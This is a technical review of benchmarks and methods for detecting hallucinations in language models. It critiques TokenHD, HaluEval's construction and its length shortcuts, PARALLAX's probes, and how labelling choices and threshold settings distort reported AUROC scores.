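Entity labels miss some errors. The phrase "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946" may contain a real institution and a plausible date but describe an election that never happened. Claude sometimes labelled such a phrase as a whole, which catches the error but makes it less clear what counts as an entity. The method also doesn't target reasoning mistakes or conflicts with a supplied text.

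### TokenHD: labels from stronger models

Mistakes in mathematical solutions are often wrong steps rather than wrong names, and a web search won't find them. Min and colleagues get their labels from other language models. Their method, TokenHD, trains small Qwen3 models (0.6 to 8 billion parameters) to score every token of a solution.

GPT-4o-mini wrote the solutions, two per problem. Four critic models (GPT-4.1, o4-mini, QwQ-32B and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1) then copied out the fragments they considered wrong. Critics often miscopy formulas, and only 64% of their fragments matched the solution exactly. After o4-mini had corrected the copies in up to three rounds, 98% matched. Each critic reviewed a solution several times, and the share of reviews in which it marked token $i$ became its score $\bar{a}_i^{(k)}$ for that token. The training label is a weighted average over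 the critics:

$$\bar{a}_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,\bar{a}_i^{(k)}, \qquad \sum_{k} w_k = 1$$

Min and colleagues chose the weights to fit reference labels on a small validation set. The reference labels for their tests came from GPT-5 and o3, which were too expensive to use on the whole training set.

The four critics' combined labels had a token F1 of 0.60 against the reference with equal weights and 0.78 with fitted weights. Using only GPT-4.1 and o4-mini with fitted weights gave 0.79, so the two weaker critics added nothing measurable to label quality.

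Most tokens in a wrong solution are still correct, and a detector could get a low training loss by scoring everything near zero. TokenHD therefore uses a weighted loss:

$$\ell_i = -\big[r_0\,\bar{a}_i \log p_i + r_1\,(1-\bar{a}_i)\log(1-p_i)\big]$$

where $r_1$ is the share of the solution's tokens that the labels score above a threshold and $r_0$ is the share at or below it. If 5% of the tokens are hallucinated, a mistake on one of them counts 0.95 and a mistake on a correct token 0.05. The 5% and the 95% then have equal total weight. This improved F1 on all four mathematical test sets.

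The table gives token F1 on wrong solutions from two of those sets, and the share of tokens left unmarked in correct solutions. The first three models were prompted to point out the errors.

| Detector | F1, Math-500 | F1, AIME 2025 | Unmarked in correct solutions, Math-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.495 | 0.489 | 0.998 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.551 | 0.562 | 0.998 |
| o4-mini | 0.714 | 0.761 | 0.999 |
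| TokenHD-0.6B | 0.636 | 0.643 | 0.948 |
| TokenHD-8B | 0.646 | 0.689 | 0.987 |

The 0.6-billion-parameter detector beats QwQ-32B, a reasoning model about fifty times its size, which is impressive, especially as the detector writes no analysis. But it raises more false alarms. In a correct solution of 400 tokens, it would mark about 21, compared with about 5 for the 8-billion-parameter version and fewer than one for QwQ-32B. Min and colleagues say that performance rises consistently with size, but on Math-500, going from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters raises F1 by only 0.01 and mainly reduces false alarms.

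All these scores measure agreement with GPT-5 and o3. Human raters gave the reference labels for mathematics and science 4.63 out of 5, though they had help from another language model. The test also leaves out solutions with a wrong final answer in which GPT-5 and o3 found no error, and these may well contain the mistakes that are hardest to locate.

On the wrong solutions from all four test sets, TokenHD-8B has an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.90 but an F1 of only 0.64 to 0.69. The many correct tokens that are easy to classify raise the AUROC, while F1 depends on which tokens the detector marks.

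The detector trained only on mathematics did worse on program code generated by GPT-4o-mini, with an F1 of 0.49 on one set of programming problems and 0.41 on another. Adding code to the training data raised these to 0.74 and 0.70. F1 also dropped from 0.65 to 0.41 on Math-500 solutions generated by Gemini 2.0 Flash. Min and colleagues then added Gemini solutions to the training data, but F1 rose only to 0.42.

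## What HaluEval measures

Planted errors appeal to people who build tests because they don't need to be labelled afterwards. *HaluEval* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) used ChatGPT to plant errors on a large scale, and researchers still use the collection to test both language models and hallucination detectors. A good score on it is weak evidence that a detector can catch a model's own mistakes, partly because ChatGPT wrote the false answers on instruction and partly because they are easy to tell apart from the right ones without any factual knowledge.

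### Four parts

HaluEval has 35,000 examples.

| Part | Examples | Starting material | Source of the hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 10,000 | HotpotQA | ChatGPT, told to write a false answer |
| Dialogue | 10,000 | OpenDialKG, conversations that draw on a database of facts | ChatGPT, told to write a false reply |
| Summarisation | 10,000 | CNN/Daily Mail news articles | ChatGPT, told to write a false summary |
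| General queries | 5,000 | Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions | ChatGPT's ordinary mistakes |

For the question-answering part, ChatGPT received a question, its right answer and a passage with the relevant facts. It had to write a plausible but incorrect answer, and the prompt described four ways to do so: contradict the passage, misunderstand the question, answer at the wrong level of detail, or draw a conclusion that the passage doesn't support. In the dialogue part, ChatGPT replaced a name with a similar one, a dissimilar one or one of a different type. In the summarization part, a false summary could contradict the article, add something false, or add something true that the article doesn't support.

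ChatGPT wrote two false answers for each test example, one after reading all the instructions at once and one after learning them in stages. It was then given a second prompt to pick the better of the two. The worked examples in that prompt pair a right answer with a false one. Li, Cheng and colleagues hoped these examples would lead ChatGPT to pick the false answer closest to the truth, which would make the test harder.

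If one of the two candidates happened to be right, ChatGPT would presumably choose it during this filtering step, and the dataset would label it as a hallucination. Li, Cheng and colleagues report no human check of these 30,000 examples and concede that the generated samples still need quality control.

The instructions make some doubtful labels likely. Just over half of the false answers in the question-answering part (5,102 of 10,000) follow the "wrong level of detail" pattern, and an answer can be too general without being false. The summarisation prompt has a similar problem in its example of an unsupported summary, which is based on a news story about a neglected chameleon that was found in Marl Park and had to be put down. The supposedly hallucinated summary says that a chameleon found in a Cardiff park was put down after its owners abandoned and neglected it. Nearly all of that is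 in the story. The story never mentions Cardiff, but the summary given as correct also mentions Cardiff Bay.

People labelled the replies to the general queries. ChatGPT wrote three replies to each Alpaca instruction, and Li, Cheng and colleagues kept the 5,000 instructions whose replies differed most in meaning. Thirty annotators, chosen because they agreed best with the researchers on trial examples, looked for unverifiable, false or irrelevant content and copied out the words at fault. Three annotators judged each reply, and the majority view became its label. Agreement was high, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.811 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level). The annotators found hallucinations in 977 replies, or 19.5%.

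The instructions were selected to provoke errors, so the 19.5% is not ChatGPT's ordinary error rate. The selection also tends to exclude self-consistent errors, because an instruction that drew the same wrong reply three times would have been judged unlikely to provoke errors and dropped. This part of HaluEval should therefore overstate how well detectors that compare samples work.

### One item and the task

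In a typical item from the question-answering part, the question is which political party the man who opened the Royal Spa Centre in 1972 belonged to. The right answer is "Conservative" and the false one is "Labour Party".

In the main test, the model gets the question, one of the two answers, picked at random, and a description of the kinds of hallucination, with examples. It has to reply "Yes" if the answer contains a hallucination and "No" if it doesn't. The score is the percentage of correct replies. *aiXamine* (2025), a later set of safety and security tests, includes HaluEval in the same form, with one factual or hallucinated text per prompt.

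The question-answering and dialogue tests are closed-book, because the prompt leaves out the passage that ChatGPT had when it wrote the false answer. The summarisation test is context-grounded, because the prompt includes the article. "Hallucination" therefore means roughly "false" in the first two tests and "unsupported by the article" in the third, where even a true statement can count as a hallucination.

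The accuracies from 2023 are now mainly of historical interest. The last row of the table is a rule that answers "No" every time.

| Model | Question answering | Dialogue | Summarisation | General queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) | 62.6% | 72.4% | 58.5% | 79.4% |
| Claude 2 | 69.8% | 64.7% | 57.8% | 75.0% |
| text-davinci-003 | 49.7% | 68.4% | 48.1% | 80.4% |
| GPT-3 | 49.2% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 72.7% |
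| Llama 2-Chat, 7B | 49.6% | 44.0% | 49.6% | 20.5% |
| Alpaca, 7B | 6.7% | 17.6% | 20.6% | 9.5% |
| Always "No" | about 50% | about 50% | about 50% | 80.5% |

None of the eleven models in the original comparison did better on general queries than a rule of always answering "No", which would score 80.5%. Llama 2 scored 20.5%, close to the 19.5% for always answering "Yes", so it probably answered "Yes" almost every time. Alpaca's 6.7% is too low to be explained by bad judgement on a two-way choice. More likely, it often failed to give a usable "Yes" or "No". A second table in the same paper gives a different figure for ChatGPT on general queries, 86.2%.

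A single accuracy figure doesn't show which kind of mistake a model makes. Li, Cheng and colleagues found that ChatGPT failed to recognise 3,109 false answers in the question-answering part. If half of the 10,000 answers it saw were false, it missed about 62% of the false ones and wrongly flagged about 13% of the correct ones. By the same calculation, it missed 18% of the false dialogue replies but wrongly flagged 37% of the correct ones. It missed 77% of the false summaries.

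The HaluEval paper attributes most of the failures on summaries to summaries that are true but unsupported. This may be right, but the paper's figures can't both be correct, because it counts 3,106 missed summaries of that kind and, in an appendix, only 2,614 in the whole dataset.

Three variations on the test gave mixed results. Supplying facts retrieved from Wikipedia raised ChatGPT's accuracy on question answering from 62.6% to 76.8%, but on dialogue only from 72.4% to 73.8%. Asking it to reason before answering raised accuracy slightly on summaries, lowered it slightly on question answering and dialogue, and barely changed it on general queries. The third variation gave ChatGPT the correct text alongside the hallucinated one to see whether it could tell them apart, and accuracy fell to 49.2% on question answering and 49.5% on summaries. Li, Cheng and colleagues took this as a sign that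 the two texts are very similar and that the benchmark is hard.

### Mistakes written to order

ChatGPT had the right answer when it wrote "Labour Party". A model that makes this mistake on its own either hasn't learned the answer or has learned the wrong one, and detectors based on token probabilities or hidden states look for signs of this. When researchers run another model on HaluEval, they feed it the existing answers (teacher forcing) instead of having it generate its own. A model that has learned the right answer may react strongly to a false one that it would never have generated, as with the planted wrong sums in the test of spilled energy.

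Liang, Song and colleagues (2023) made this objection early, in *UHGEval*. They argue that when instructions dictate the kind of error, it is hard to know whether models would make such errors by themselves, and that comparisons of hidden states in true and false passages should use freely generated errors. For their own dataset, they had five Chinese models continue news articles without telling them to make things up. GPT-4 checked the keywords of each continuation against the rest of the article, and people rechecked its verdicts. This left 5,141 hallucinated continuations from 17,714 candidates.

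Their method doesn't use errors that a model was told to write, but it still selects its examples. Of the five continuations of an article, they took the three most fluent and kept the one that shared the fewest keywords with the original. Their objection to deliberate errors doesn't apply to HaluEval's general queries, which ChatGPT answered without being told to make mistakes. But ChatGPT wrote those replies, so when a researcher runs them through Llama, they are teacher-forced text that Llama didn't generate.

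*A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) separates tests of detectors from tests of how often a model hallucinates. The main HaluEval score measures how well a prompted model recognises a false text. It does not measure how often a model makes errors, since a model could recognise false texts well and still make things up often. In its original form, it also does not measure the quality of a separate detector.

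HaluEval 2.0 is a different test from HaluEval, despite the name. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) built it in *The Dawn After the Dark* to study false statements in answers that the tested models write themselves. Bang and colleagues describe it as 8,770 questions in five domains. A system based on GPT-4 looks for the false statements, and *The Dawn After the Dark* acknowledges that this may introduce some errors. The micro hallucination rate is the average share of an answer's statements that are false, and the macro rate is the share of answers with at least one false statement. If a model gives two answers of four statements each and one of the eight statements is false, its micro rate is 12.5% and its macro rate is 50%. Lower rates are better, unlike HaluEval scores, where higher is better.

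### Picking the shorter answer

*Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026), which proposes a detector based on hidden states, leaves HaluEval out of its tests because the dataset's right and false answers are easy to separate without a language model. Picking the shorter of the two answers gives the right one 95.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Right answers are 11.6 tokens shorter on average.

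Wording also helps a classifier separate the right answers from the false ones. People wrote the right answers and ChatGPT wrote the false ones, so the classifier can learn to recognise the author instead of the error. A bag-of-words classifier, which counts the words in an answer and ignores their order, reached an AUROC of 0.966 without access to any model's computations.

The length rule compares the two answers to the same question, which the standard HaluEval task never shows together. The bag-of-words classifier scores each answer separately, so its result applies directly to detectors that do the same. The lengths and the short human-written answers suggest that both results come from the question-answering part of HaluEval. The summaries may be less affected, since both versions of each summary are longer.

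How HaluEval's false answers were written explains much of the length gap. HotpotQA's answers are often a name or a single word. Li, Cheng and colleagues let ChatGPT write false answers up to about five words longer than the right one, and it evidently often exceeded that limit. One example in their recognition prompt is a 22-word false answer, with lengths in miles and kilometres, to a question about whether two canals are equally long.

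ChatGPT scored 49.2% on question answering when it was given the right answer for comparison, while a rule that only counts tokens scores 95.9%. The right and false answers are therefore less alike than Li, Cheng and colleagues supposed. ChatGPT did badly because nobody had told it that the longer answer was usually the false one. A detector trained on HaluEval's labels would learn this almost immediately, so such shortcuts are a much bigger problem for trained detectors than for prompted models, and they probably did not inflate the low accuracies of 2023.

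The same paper reports a similar shortcut in a version of TriviaQA with one right and one wrong candidate per question, where the shorter candidate is correct 88.8% of the time. This does not undermine the results in earlier sections for TriviaQA answers that models wrote themselves, although such answers can have their own length effects.

Researchers who test a trained detector on HaluEval should therefore also train a bag-of-words classifier on the same answers and report both scores. A detector's AUROC of 0.95 is less impressive when a classifier that only counts words reaches 0.97.

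### PARALLAX and its text-only control

*PARALLAX*, by Hussain and Kantarcioglu, studies this problem on a larger scale, testing 22 detection methods on Llama-3.3-70B and a few of them on eleven other open models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. The six datasets are HaluEval, TruthfulQA, RAGTruth, HaluBench, a medical set called MedHallu and a set of legal questions.

One of the methods is their own supervised probe, DRIFT. It takes hidden states from four layers, at 60%, 70%, 80% and 85% of the network's depth, and averages each over the answer's tokens. For every pair of layers $a$ and $b$, it computes

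$$\phi_{ab} = \Big[\,\mathbf{h}^{(b)} - \mathbf{h}^{(a)},\;\; \cos\big(\mathbf{h}^{(a)}, \mathbf{h}^{(b)}\big),\;\; \big\|\mathbf{h}^{(b)} - \mathbf{h}^{(a)}\big\|\,\Big]$$

where $\mathbf{h}^{(a)}$ is the averaged state at layer $a$. The idea is that the change from layer to layer may say more about truth than the state at any single layer. With Llama-3.3-70B, the six pairs give 49,164 numbers, and a logistic regression trained on truth labels turns them into a score.

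To find out how much the text alone gives away, Hussain and Kantarcioglu also computed a control that uses no hidden states:

$$s = \cos\big(\text{tfidf}(r_{\text{hal}}),\, \text{tfidf}(r_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

Here $r_{\text{hal}}$ is the hallucinated answer, $r_{\text{ref}}$ is the right one, and tfidf represents a text by its words, giving rare words more weight. If a detector's AUROC is within 0.05 of the control's, they treat the detector's success as an artefact of the dataset.

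These are AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B on four of the six datasets:

| Method | HaluEval | TruthfulQA | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRIFT | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| The same layers without differences | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| SAPLMA, an earlier supervised probe | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| Variance of hidden states over ten samples | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
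| Mean token log-probability | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Text-only control | 0.98 | 0.69 | not given | 0.77 |

DRIFT's AUROC on HaluEval fell from 0.96 to 0.62 when the test was repeated with answers that Llama generated itself. Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that most of the first score came from the way the dataset was made, and that the supervised probes' 0.91 on HaluBench shows what detectors can really do. Their explanation of the HaluEval score is probably right, but their conclusion about HaluBench is much less secure.

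In this comparison, DRIFT's central idea, taking differences between hidden states, also adds little. Joining the hidden states without taking differences works about as well, averaging 0.718 on TruthfulQA and 0.883 on HaluBench over all twelve models, compared with 0.669 and 0.879 for DRIFT. SAPLMA, which reads only one layer, averages 0.706 and 0.879.

### Does HaluEval show both answers?

Hussain and Kantarcioglu blame the HaluEval result on the benchmark's format. They write that HaluEval puts the correct and hallucinated answers in the same prompt, and their diagram shows a prompt followed by both answers, each labelled.

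HaluEval's standard recognition prompts contain one answer. ChatGPT is given the right answer when it is told to write a false one for the dataset, and it was given both answers in a side experiment, where it scored 49%. Hussain and Kantarcioglu may have built their own prompts containing both answers, in which case their score of 0.96 applies to those prompts and not to HaluEval.

The control is inconclusive because its formula can be computed only if the right answer is already known. It also yields one number for each pair of answers, whereas an AUROC requires a score for each answer. The、control could instead be read as comparing each answer with the reference answer. "Conservative" would then match perfectly and "Labour Party" not at all, so the control would separate them without any knowledge of politics, but only by using the reference answer, which a real detector doesn't have. This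 reading also doesn't explain why the control gets only 0.69 on TruthfulQA, where a right answer should match itself just as well.

The bag-of-words result is better evidence for the same complaint, since that classifier sees only the answer. The length and wording of HaluEval's answers do give detectors a serious shortcut.

SAPLMA's 0.54 on HaluEval is still puzzling. Word counts separate the two classes at 0.966, so a probe trained on the same kind of labels should be able to find the difference in the hidden states. SAPLMA uses only the last token, while DRIFT averages over the whole answer. This may explain some of the gap between them, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

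### Who wrote the answers in HaluBench and RAGTruth?

*PARALLAX* divides its datasets into "teacher-forced" ones, where the answer text is in the prompt, and "live-generation" ones, where the model responds freely. It puts RAGTruth and HaluBench in the live-generation group, and the claim that SAPLMA and DRIFT really work depends on HaluBench being in that group.

The label is misleading for RAGTruth. Other systems wrote the answers that people annotated, and the dataset came out in 2024, before Meta released Llama-3.3-70B that December. Llama-3.3-70B must therefore have processed the answers as prewritten text, which makes them teacher-forced in the sense used here. RAGTruth is still more realistic than HaluEval because its answers are genuine attempts rather than deliberately written errors, but the hidden states come from a model that did not make the mistakes.

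HaluBench also appears to use ready-made answers. It comes from the company Patronus AI, as does the judge model Lynx. *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG* (2025) says that Lynx takes a question, a document and a finished answer, and marks the answer PASS or FAIL. It also says that Patronus AI released several question sets with annotated responses from various language models. Hussain and Kantarcioglu test twelve models on HaluBench and list a single set of 500 examples, half of them hallucinated. If each model had written its own answers, the share of hallucinations would have differed between models, so the exact half suggests that the examples were drawn from an existing set of labelled answers.

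Their own results add to the doubt:

- The text-only control scores 0.77 on HaluBench, higher than its 0.69 on TruthfulQA and 0.71 on MedHallu, both of which they class as contaminated. Their diagram nevertheless puts the control at about 0.50 for live-generation data.
- A DRIFT probe trained on HaluEval scores 0.725 on HaluBench, the best transfer between any two different datasets in the study. They cite this as transfer within one type of dataset, although they put the two datasets in opposite groups.
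- Performance on HaluBench hardly depends on the model. Phi-4-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, scores 0.900 with DRIFT, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama scores 0.915. About 20 training examples are enough to get close to the final result.

A detector that learns from 20 examples and works equally well on small and large models may be using a simple cue in the text. It may also be doing something legitimate but easy, such as detecting that an answer doesn't fit a supplied document. Training a text classifier on the same examples as the probe would distinguish these explanations, but *PARALLAX* doesn't include that experiment. Until someone runs it, the 0.91 shows that supervised probes can classify HaluBench's answers, but not that they can detect a model's own errors.

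### The fall from 0.96 to 0.62

The HaluEval repeat is the only experiment in *PARALLAX* that clearly changes who wrote the answers while keeping the detector and the questions the same. Its result fits older evidence, since SAPLMA also did worse on sentences a model had written itself than on tidy prepared statements.

The size of the fall is harder to interpret because Hussain and Kantarcioglu do not explain how they labelled the generated answers, how many were wrong or whether they retrained DRIFT on them. If they kept the probe trained on prewritten answers, the 0.62 partly reflects the move to unfamiliar text, and a retrained probe might do better. If they retrained it, the 0.62 is a fairer estimate of what the method can do. In both cases, the loss of the shortcut may not explain the whole fall, because the errors were also now Llama's own, which may be harder to detect than prewritten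 ones even when neither set contains a shortcut.

The starting score is also uncertain. The main table gives DRIFT 0.96 on HaluEval, a table of verification results gives 0.910, and a table of transfer results gives 0.640 for a probe trained and tested on HaluEval. On MedHallu the corresponding figures are 0.55, 0.890 and 0.401. At least some of these figures must come from different experiments or be wrong.

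The confidence intervals don't match the stated design either. Hussain and Kantarcioglu say they held out 20% of each dataset for testing, which would be 100 HaluBench examples. With that many examples, an AUROC of 0.915 would have an uncertainty of about 0.06 either way, by a standard approximation. They report an interval of 0.889 to 0.938, or about 0.025 either way, which is what all 500 examples would give. They may have pooled scores from several rounds of cross-validation, but they don't say so.

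### The 0.78 on RAGTruth

Hussain and Kantarcioglu state that all 22 methods score between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, and they present the dataset as an unsolved problem for detectors based on hidden states. But their main table includes scores outside that range, with 0.78 for the variance method and 0.39 for PRISM, a supervised probe that prompts the model to consider whether the text is true.

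If the 0.78 is correct, Hussain and Kantarcioglu's own variance method does well on the dataset they call unsolved, but there is reason to distrust the figure. The method trains a logistic regression on how much the hidden states vary over ten sampled answers, and it scores 0.27 on TruthfulQA. Hussain and Kantarcioglu attribute this to popular myths producing unusually low variance, which reverses the signal. But a classifier trained on TruthfulQA's labels would have learned to associate low variance with myths and would have scored above 0.5. A result so far below chance points to an error in the code or the evaluation, which could also have affected the 0.78.

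According to an appendix, all text generation used a temperature of 0 to eliminate random variation. The ten samples for each question should therefore be practically identical, leaving the sampling methods almost no disagreement to measure. This would explain why INSIDE, the method behind EigenScore, scores exactly 0.50 on four of the six datasets. If the appendix is accurate, the near-chance results for INSIDE are not evidence against it, and the test of SelfCheckGPT was not fair.

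Other studies have also done better on RAGTruth. When Shapiro and colleagues tested HALT with Llama-3.1-8B, even plain perplexity reached an AUROC of 0.63, while *PARALLAX* reports 0.52 for mean log-probability. The two studies used different models and different samples of the dataset, so their scores needn't agree. Still, the better results make it unlikely that RAGTruth's errors are undetectable in general. DRIFT and SAPLMA may have done poorly partly because they were trained on only about 400 examples.

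## Labelling free answers and choosing a threshold

Letting a model write its own answers avoids the shortcuts in HaluEval's prewritten ones, but then nobody knows in advance which answers are wrong. Researchers usually have software compare each answer with a reference answer from the dataset and treat the result as the true label. If the comparison is biased, a poor detector can look good. Anyone using the detector must also choose a threshold for raising an alarm.

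### Four ways to mark an answer

The oldest method counts shared words, usually with ROUGE-L, the measure that lexical similarity applies to pairs of samples. If the longest sequence shared by the answer and the reference has $\ell$ words, the answer $n$ and the reference $m$, the usual F1 version of the score is

$$F = \frac{2\ell}{n + m}$$

*The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written. The model replies "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." The reference answer is "1813", so the score is 2/(12 + 1) = 0.15. This is below the paper's cutoff of 0.3, so the answer counts as a hallucination. When the reference is a single word, every correct answer of more than five words is mislabelled in the same way.

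Word overlap also makes the opposite mistake. "23 episodes" scores 0.5 against the reference "24 episodes" and passes.

A partial remedy is to use only recall, the share of the reference's words that appear in the shared sequence, and to require that it be 100%. The 1813 answer then passes and "23 episodes" fails. But a model could pass by listing several candidate answers, as Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) warn in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*.

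Learned similarity measures compare meaning instead of words. Bouchard and Chauhan describe BLEURT, which the HaloScope experiments used for their labels, as a model trained to reproduce human judgements of how similar two texts are. However, similar texts can still differ on a key number. Janiak and colleagues tested BERTScore, which compares word embeddings, but not BLEURT. BERTScore separated answers that a judge model labelled right from those it labelled wrong with an AUROC of 0.77 for Llama's answers and 0.73 for Mistral's. ROUGE did better, at 0.88 and 0.83. AUROC does not depend on a cutoff, so much of ROUGE's trouble comes from choosing one. Santilli and colleagues found that the best cutoff varies with the task and with how wordy the answers are.

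A judge model takes the question, the reference and the answer, and labels the answer right or wrong. It can accept a full sentence where the reference has one word. Its labels depend on the choice of model and prompt. Santilli and colleagues also warn that if the same model supplies the detector's score, the judge and the detector may make the same mistakes. Villani and colleagues, for example, used GPT-4.1-nano to judge answers from ten models, including GPT-4.1-nano itself. The reference answer in the prompt should reduce this risk.

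Human labels are the standard for checking the other three methods, but people label slowly and don't always agree. Santilli and colleagues had four annotators label each of 450 answers. Two kinds of judge model agreed best with the annotators, followed by ROUGE-L recall. Most of the common word-overlap and embedding measures agreed poorly.

### The Illusion of Progress

Janiak and colleagues tested how much the labelling method changes the apparent quality of detectors. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 answered 3,610 questions from NQ-Open, 3,842 from TriviaQA and 4,150 from SQuAD without a source text. Each model answered every question twice, once with only the question in the prompt and once with five added examples showing how short an answer should be. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers.

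Three annotators also checked 200 of Mistral's answers to NQ-Open questions. The published precision and recall correspond to these counts:

| Label | Wrong answers marked wrong, of 70 | Right answers marked wrong, of 130 | Agreement with people (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L, cutoff 0.3 | 67 | 100 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67 | 24 | 0.72 |

Both methods catch nearly all the wrong answers, but ROUGE also marks most of the right ones as wrong. (One passage of the paper wrongly describes ROUGE as having high precision.) The judge is much better, though its 24 mistakes in 130 are not negligible. Janiak and colleagues chose the sample to include cases where ROUGE and the judge disagreed, so neither method's error rate is typical. But the full data also suggest that ROUGE rejects many right answers. Without worked examples, Mistral got 39.0% of the NQ-Open questions right according to the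 judge and 7.8% according to ROUGE.

The next table gives detectors' AUROCs under the two labels, averaged over the three datasets, for prompts without worked examples.

| Detector | Llama, ROUGE | Llama, judge | Mistral, ROUGE | Mistral, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.547 | 0.617 | 0.679 | 0.633 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
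| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| Length of the answer | 0.790 | 0.643 | 0.908 | 0.644 |

With ROUGE labels, counting the words in an answer beats every detector in the table for both models. With the judge's labels, semantic entropy leads for both, and EigenScore looks much weaker.

The abstract reports a drop of up to 45.9%, which is for perplexity on Mistral's NQ-Open answers. The AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584, a 31% drop from the starting value. Janiak and colleagues got 45.9% by dividing the difference by the lower number. They also conclude that performance drops steeply "across all methods", but in their table, three of the four detectors score slightly or clearly higher for Llama with the judge's labels.

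Janiak and colleagues are right that answer length is a stronger baseline than most researchers assumed. With worked examples in the prompt and the judge's labels, the average length of ten sampled answers has an AUROC of 0.721 for Llama and 0.713 for Mistral, compared with 0.773 and 0.732 for semantic entropy. Wrong answers tend to be longer. They suggest that a model elaborates to keep a wrong answer coherent, and that one error leads to others.

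Refusals may also help explain why length detects hallucinations. The judge sorts replies into correct, incorrect and refused, and Janiak and colleagues count a refusal as a hallucination. "I don't have enough information" is not a false statement, but it is longer than most short answers. Llama refused 924 of the 4,150 SQuAD questions when given worked examples, so a good part of what length detects for that model may be refusals. Mistral refused far less often, and length still worked about as well, so refusals can't be the main explanation.

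Answer length does not always work this well. Villani and colleagues, who also used a judge's labels, tested 80 pairings of model and dataset, and their entropy score beat answer length in 85% of them.

### When the label and the detector share a bias

Santilli and colleagues prove that random labelling mistakes affect AUROC differently from biased ones. For example, suppose that a model gives 50 right answers and 50 wrong ones, and that half of each group are long, so length doesn't predict whether an answer is right. Now suppose that the labelling method wrongly marks 25 of the right answers as hallucinations. Those 25 could be a random selection, or they could be all the long ones, which ROUGE tends to mislabel.

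| Labels | AUROC of a perfect detector | AUROC of answer length |
|---|---|---|
| No mistakes | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 25 right answers mislabelled at random | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| The 25 long right answers mislabelled | 0.83 | 0.83 |

Random labelling mistakes lower the perfect detector's score but leave it well ahead. When the mistakes are biased against long answers, it scores the same as a detector that counts words. The answers marked correct are then all short, so any detector that rates long answers as more likely to be wrong scores higher.

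Many detectors depend on answer length. Janiak and colleagues found, for example, that EigenScore had a correlation with length of 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral. Santilli and colleagues compared eight detection methods under seven labelling methods, using four models and four datasets. Answer length alone was competitive with the detection methods under word-overlap and embedding labels, but ranked last under the judges' labels.

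The same thing could happen with any other property that affects both the label and the detector. Santilli and colleagues suggest that writing style could be one such property when one language model judges the answers and another states its confidence in them. Style would be harder to notice than length.

### Scores that run backwards

A detector can also fail by giving higher scores to right answers than to wrong ones. In *HalluScan*, Cherif (2026) tested six methods on four small models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Each model answered 50 questions from each of TruthfulQA, Natural Questions and ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, for 600 answers in all. Software labelled the answers by comparing them with the reference answers. Cherif reports that three of the six methods gave right answers the higher scores: semantic entropy, a judge model, and a method that retrieves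 evidence and checks each claim against it. He reversed the scores from all three before reporting the results.

| Method | AUROC as designed | AUROC after reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.473 | 0.527 |
| Judge model | 0.490 | 0.510 |
| Retrieval and checking | 0.546 | 0.454 |

The first column is 1 minus the published figure. With 600 answers, an uninformative score would typically fall within about 0.05 of 0.5, and all three do, so "no detectable signal" describes them better than "inverted". Over all the answers, the retrieval method's score was even in the intended direction until Cherif reversed it.

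He suggests that semantic entropy gave this result because small models converge on popular misconceptions when they are wrong and vary their phrasing when they are right. This is plausible, but his results for separate subjects don't support it. The clearest reversal was on ARC-Challenge, where the AUROC was 0.30 as designed, but that figure rests on only five wrong answers. On TruthfulQA, which is full of misconceptions, the AUROC was 0.55 as designed and 0.45 after the correction.

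Reversing a score after seeing the test results makes a useless detector look slightly useful. Suppose a score is pure noise and the test has 50 right and 50 wrong answers. Its AUROC will fall below 0.5 about half the time. If the researcher reverses the score whenever that happens, the reported AUROC will average about 0.55 instead of 0.5. The score's direction should therefore come from the theory behind it or from a separate set of labelled answers, and stay fixed for the test. Cherif advises users to check the direction on labelled data before deployment.

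*The Illusion of Progress* may have the same problem. None of the 216 AUROCs for individual datasets in its two full tables is below 0.5, although 14 are between 0.50 and 0.53 and chance should have put some just below 0.5. The results for perplexity on Mistral's answers are particularly odd. Perplexity falls as answers get longer (the correlation is −0.42), and ROUGE marks long answers as wrong, so high perplexity should have gone with answers marked right. Yet the reported AUROC on NQ-Open is 0.852. If Janiak and colleagues chose the direction separately for each setting, their most dramatic drop is for a version of perplexity that treats low values as a sign of error, which nobody would deploy.

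### From a score to an alarm

To use a detector, somebody has to choose a threshold, and the detector flags every answer that scores above it. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 answers are hallucinated, and that the threshold catches 80% of them with a false-alarm rate of 20%. The detector flags 40 of the hallucinated answers. It also flags 20% of the 950 correct ones, which is 190. Only 40 of the 230 flagged answers, or about 17%, are hallucinated.

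In general, if a share $\pi$ of answers are hallucinated,

$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{\text{recall} \times \pi}{\text{recall} \times \pi + \text{false-alarm rate} \times (1-\pi)}$$

The same detector gets very different results on a dataset with more errors. In the experiments by Villani and colleagues, hallucination rates ranged from 4% to 78% across combinations of model and dataset, with a median of 27%.

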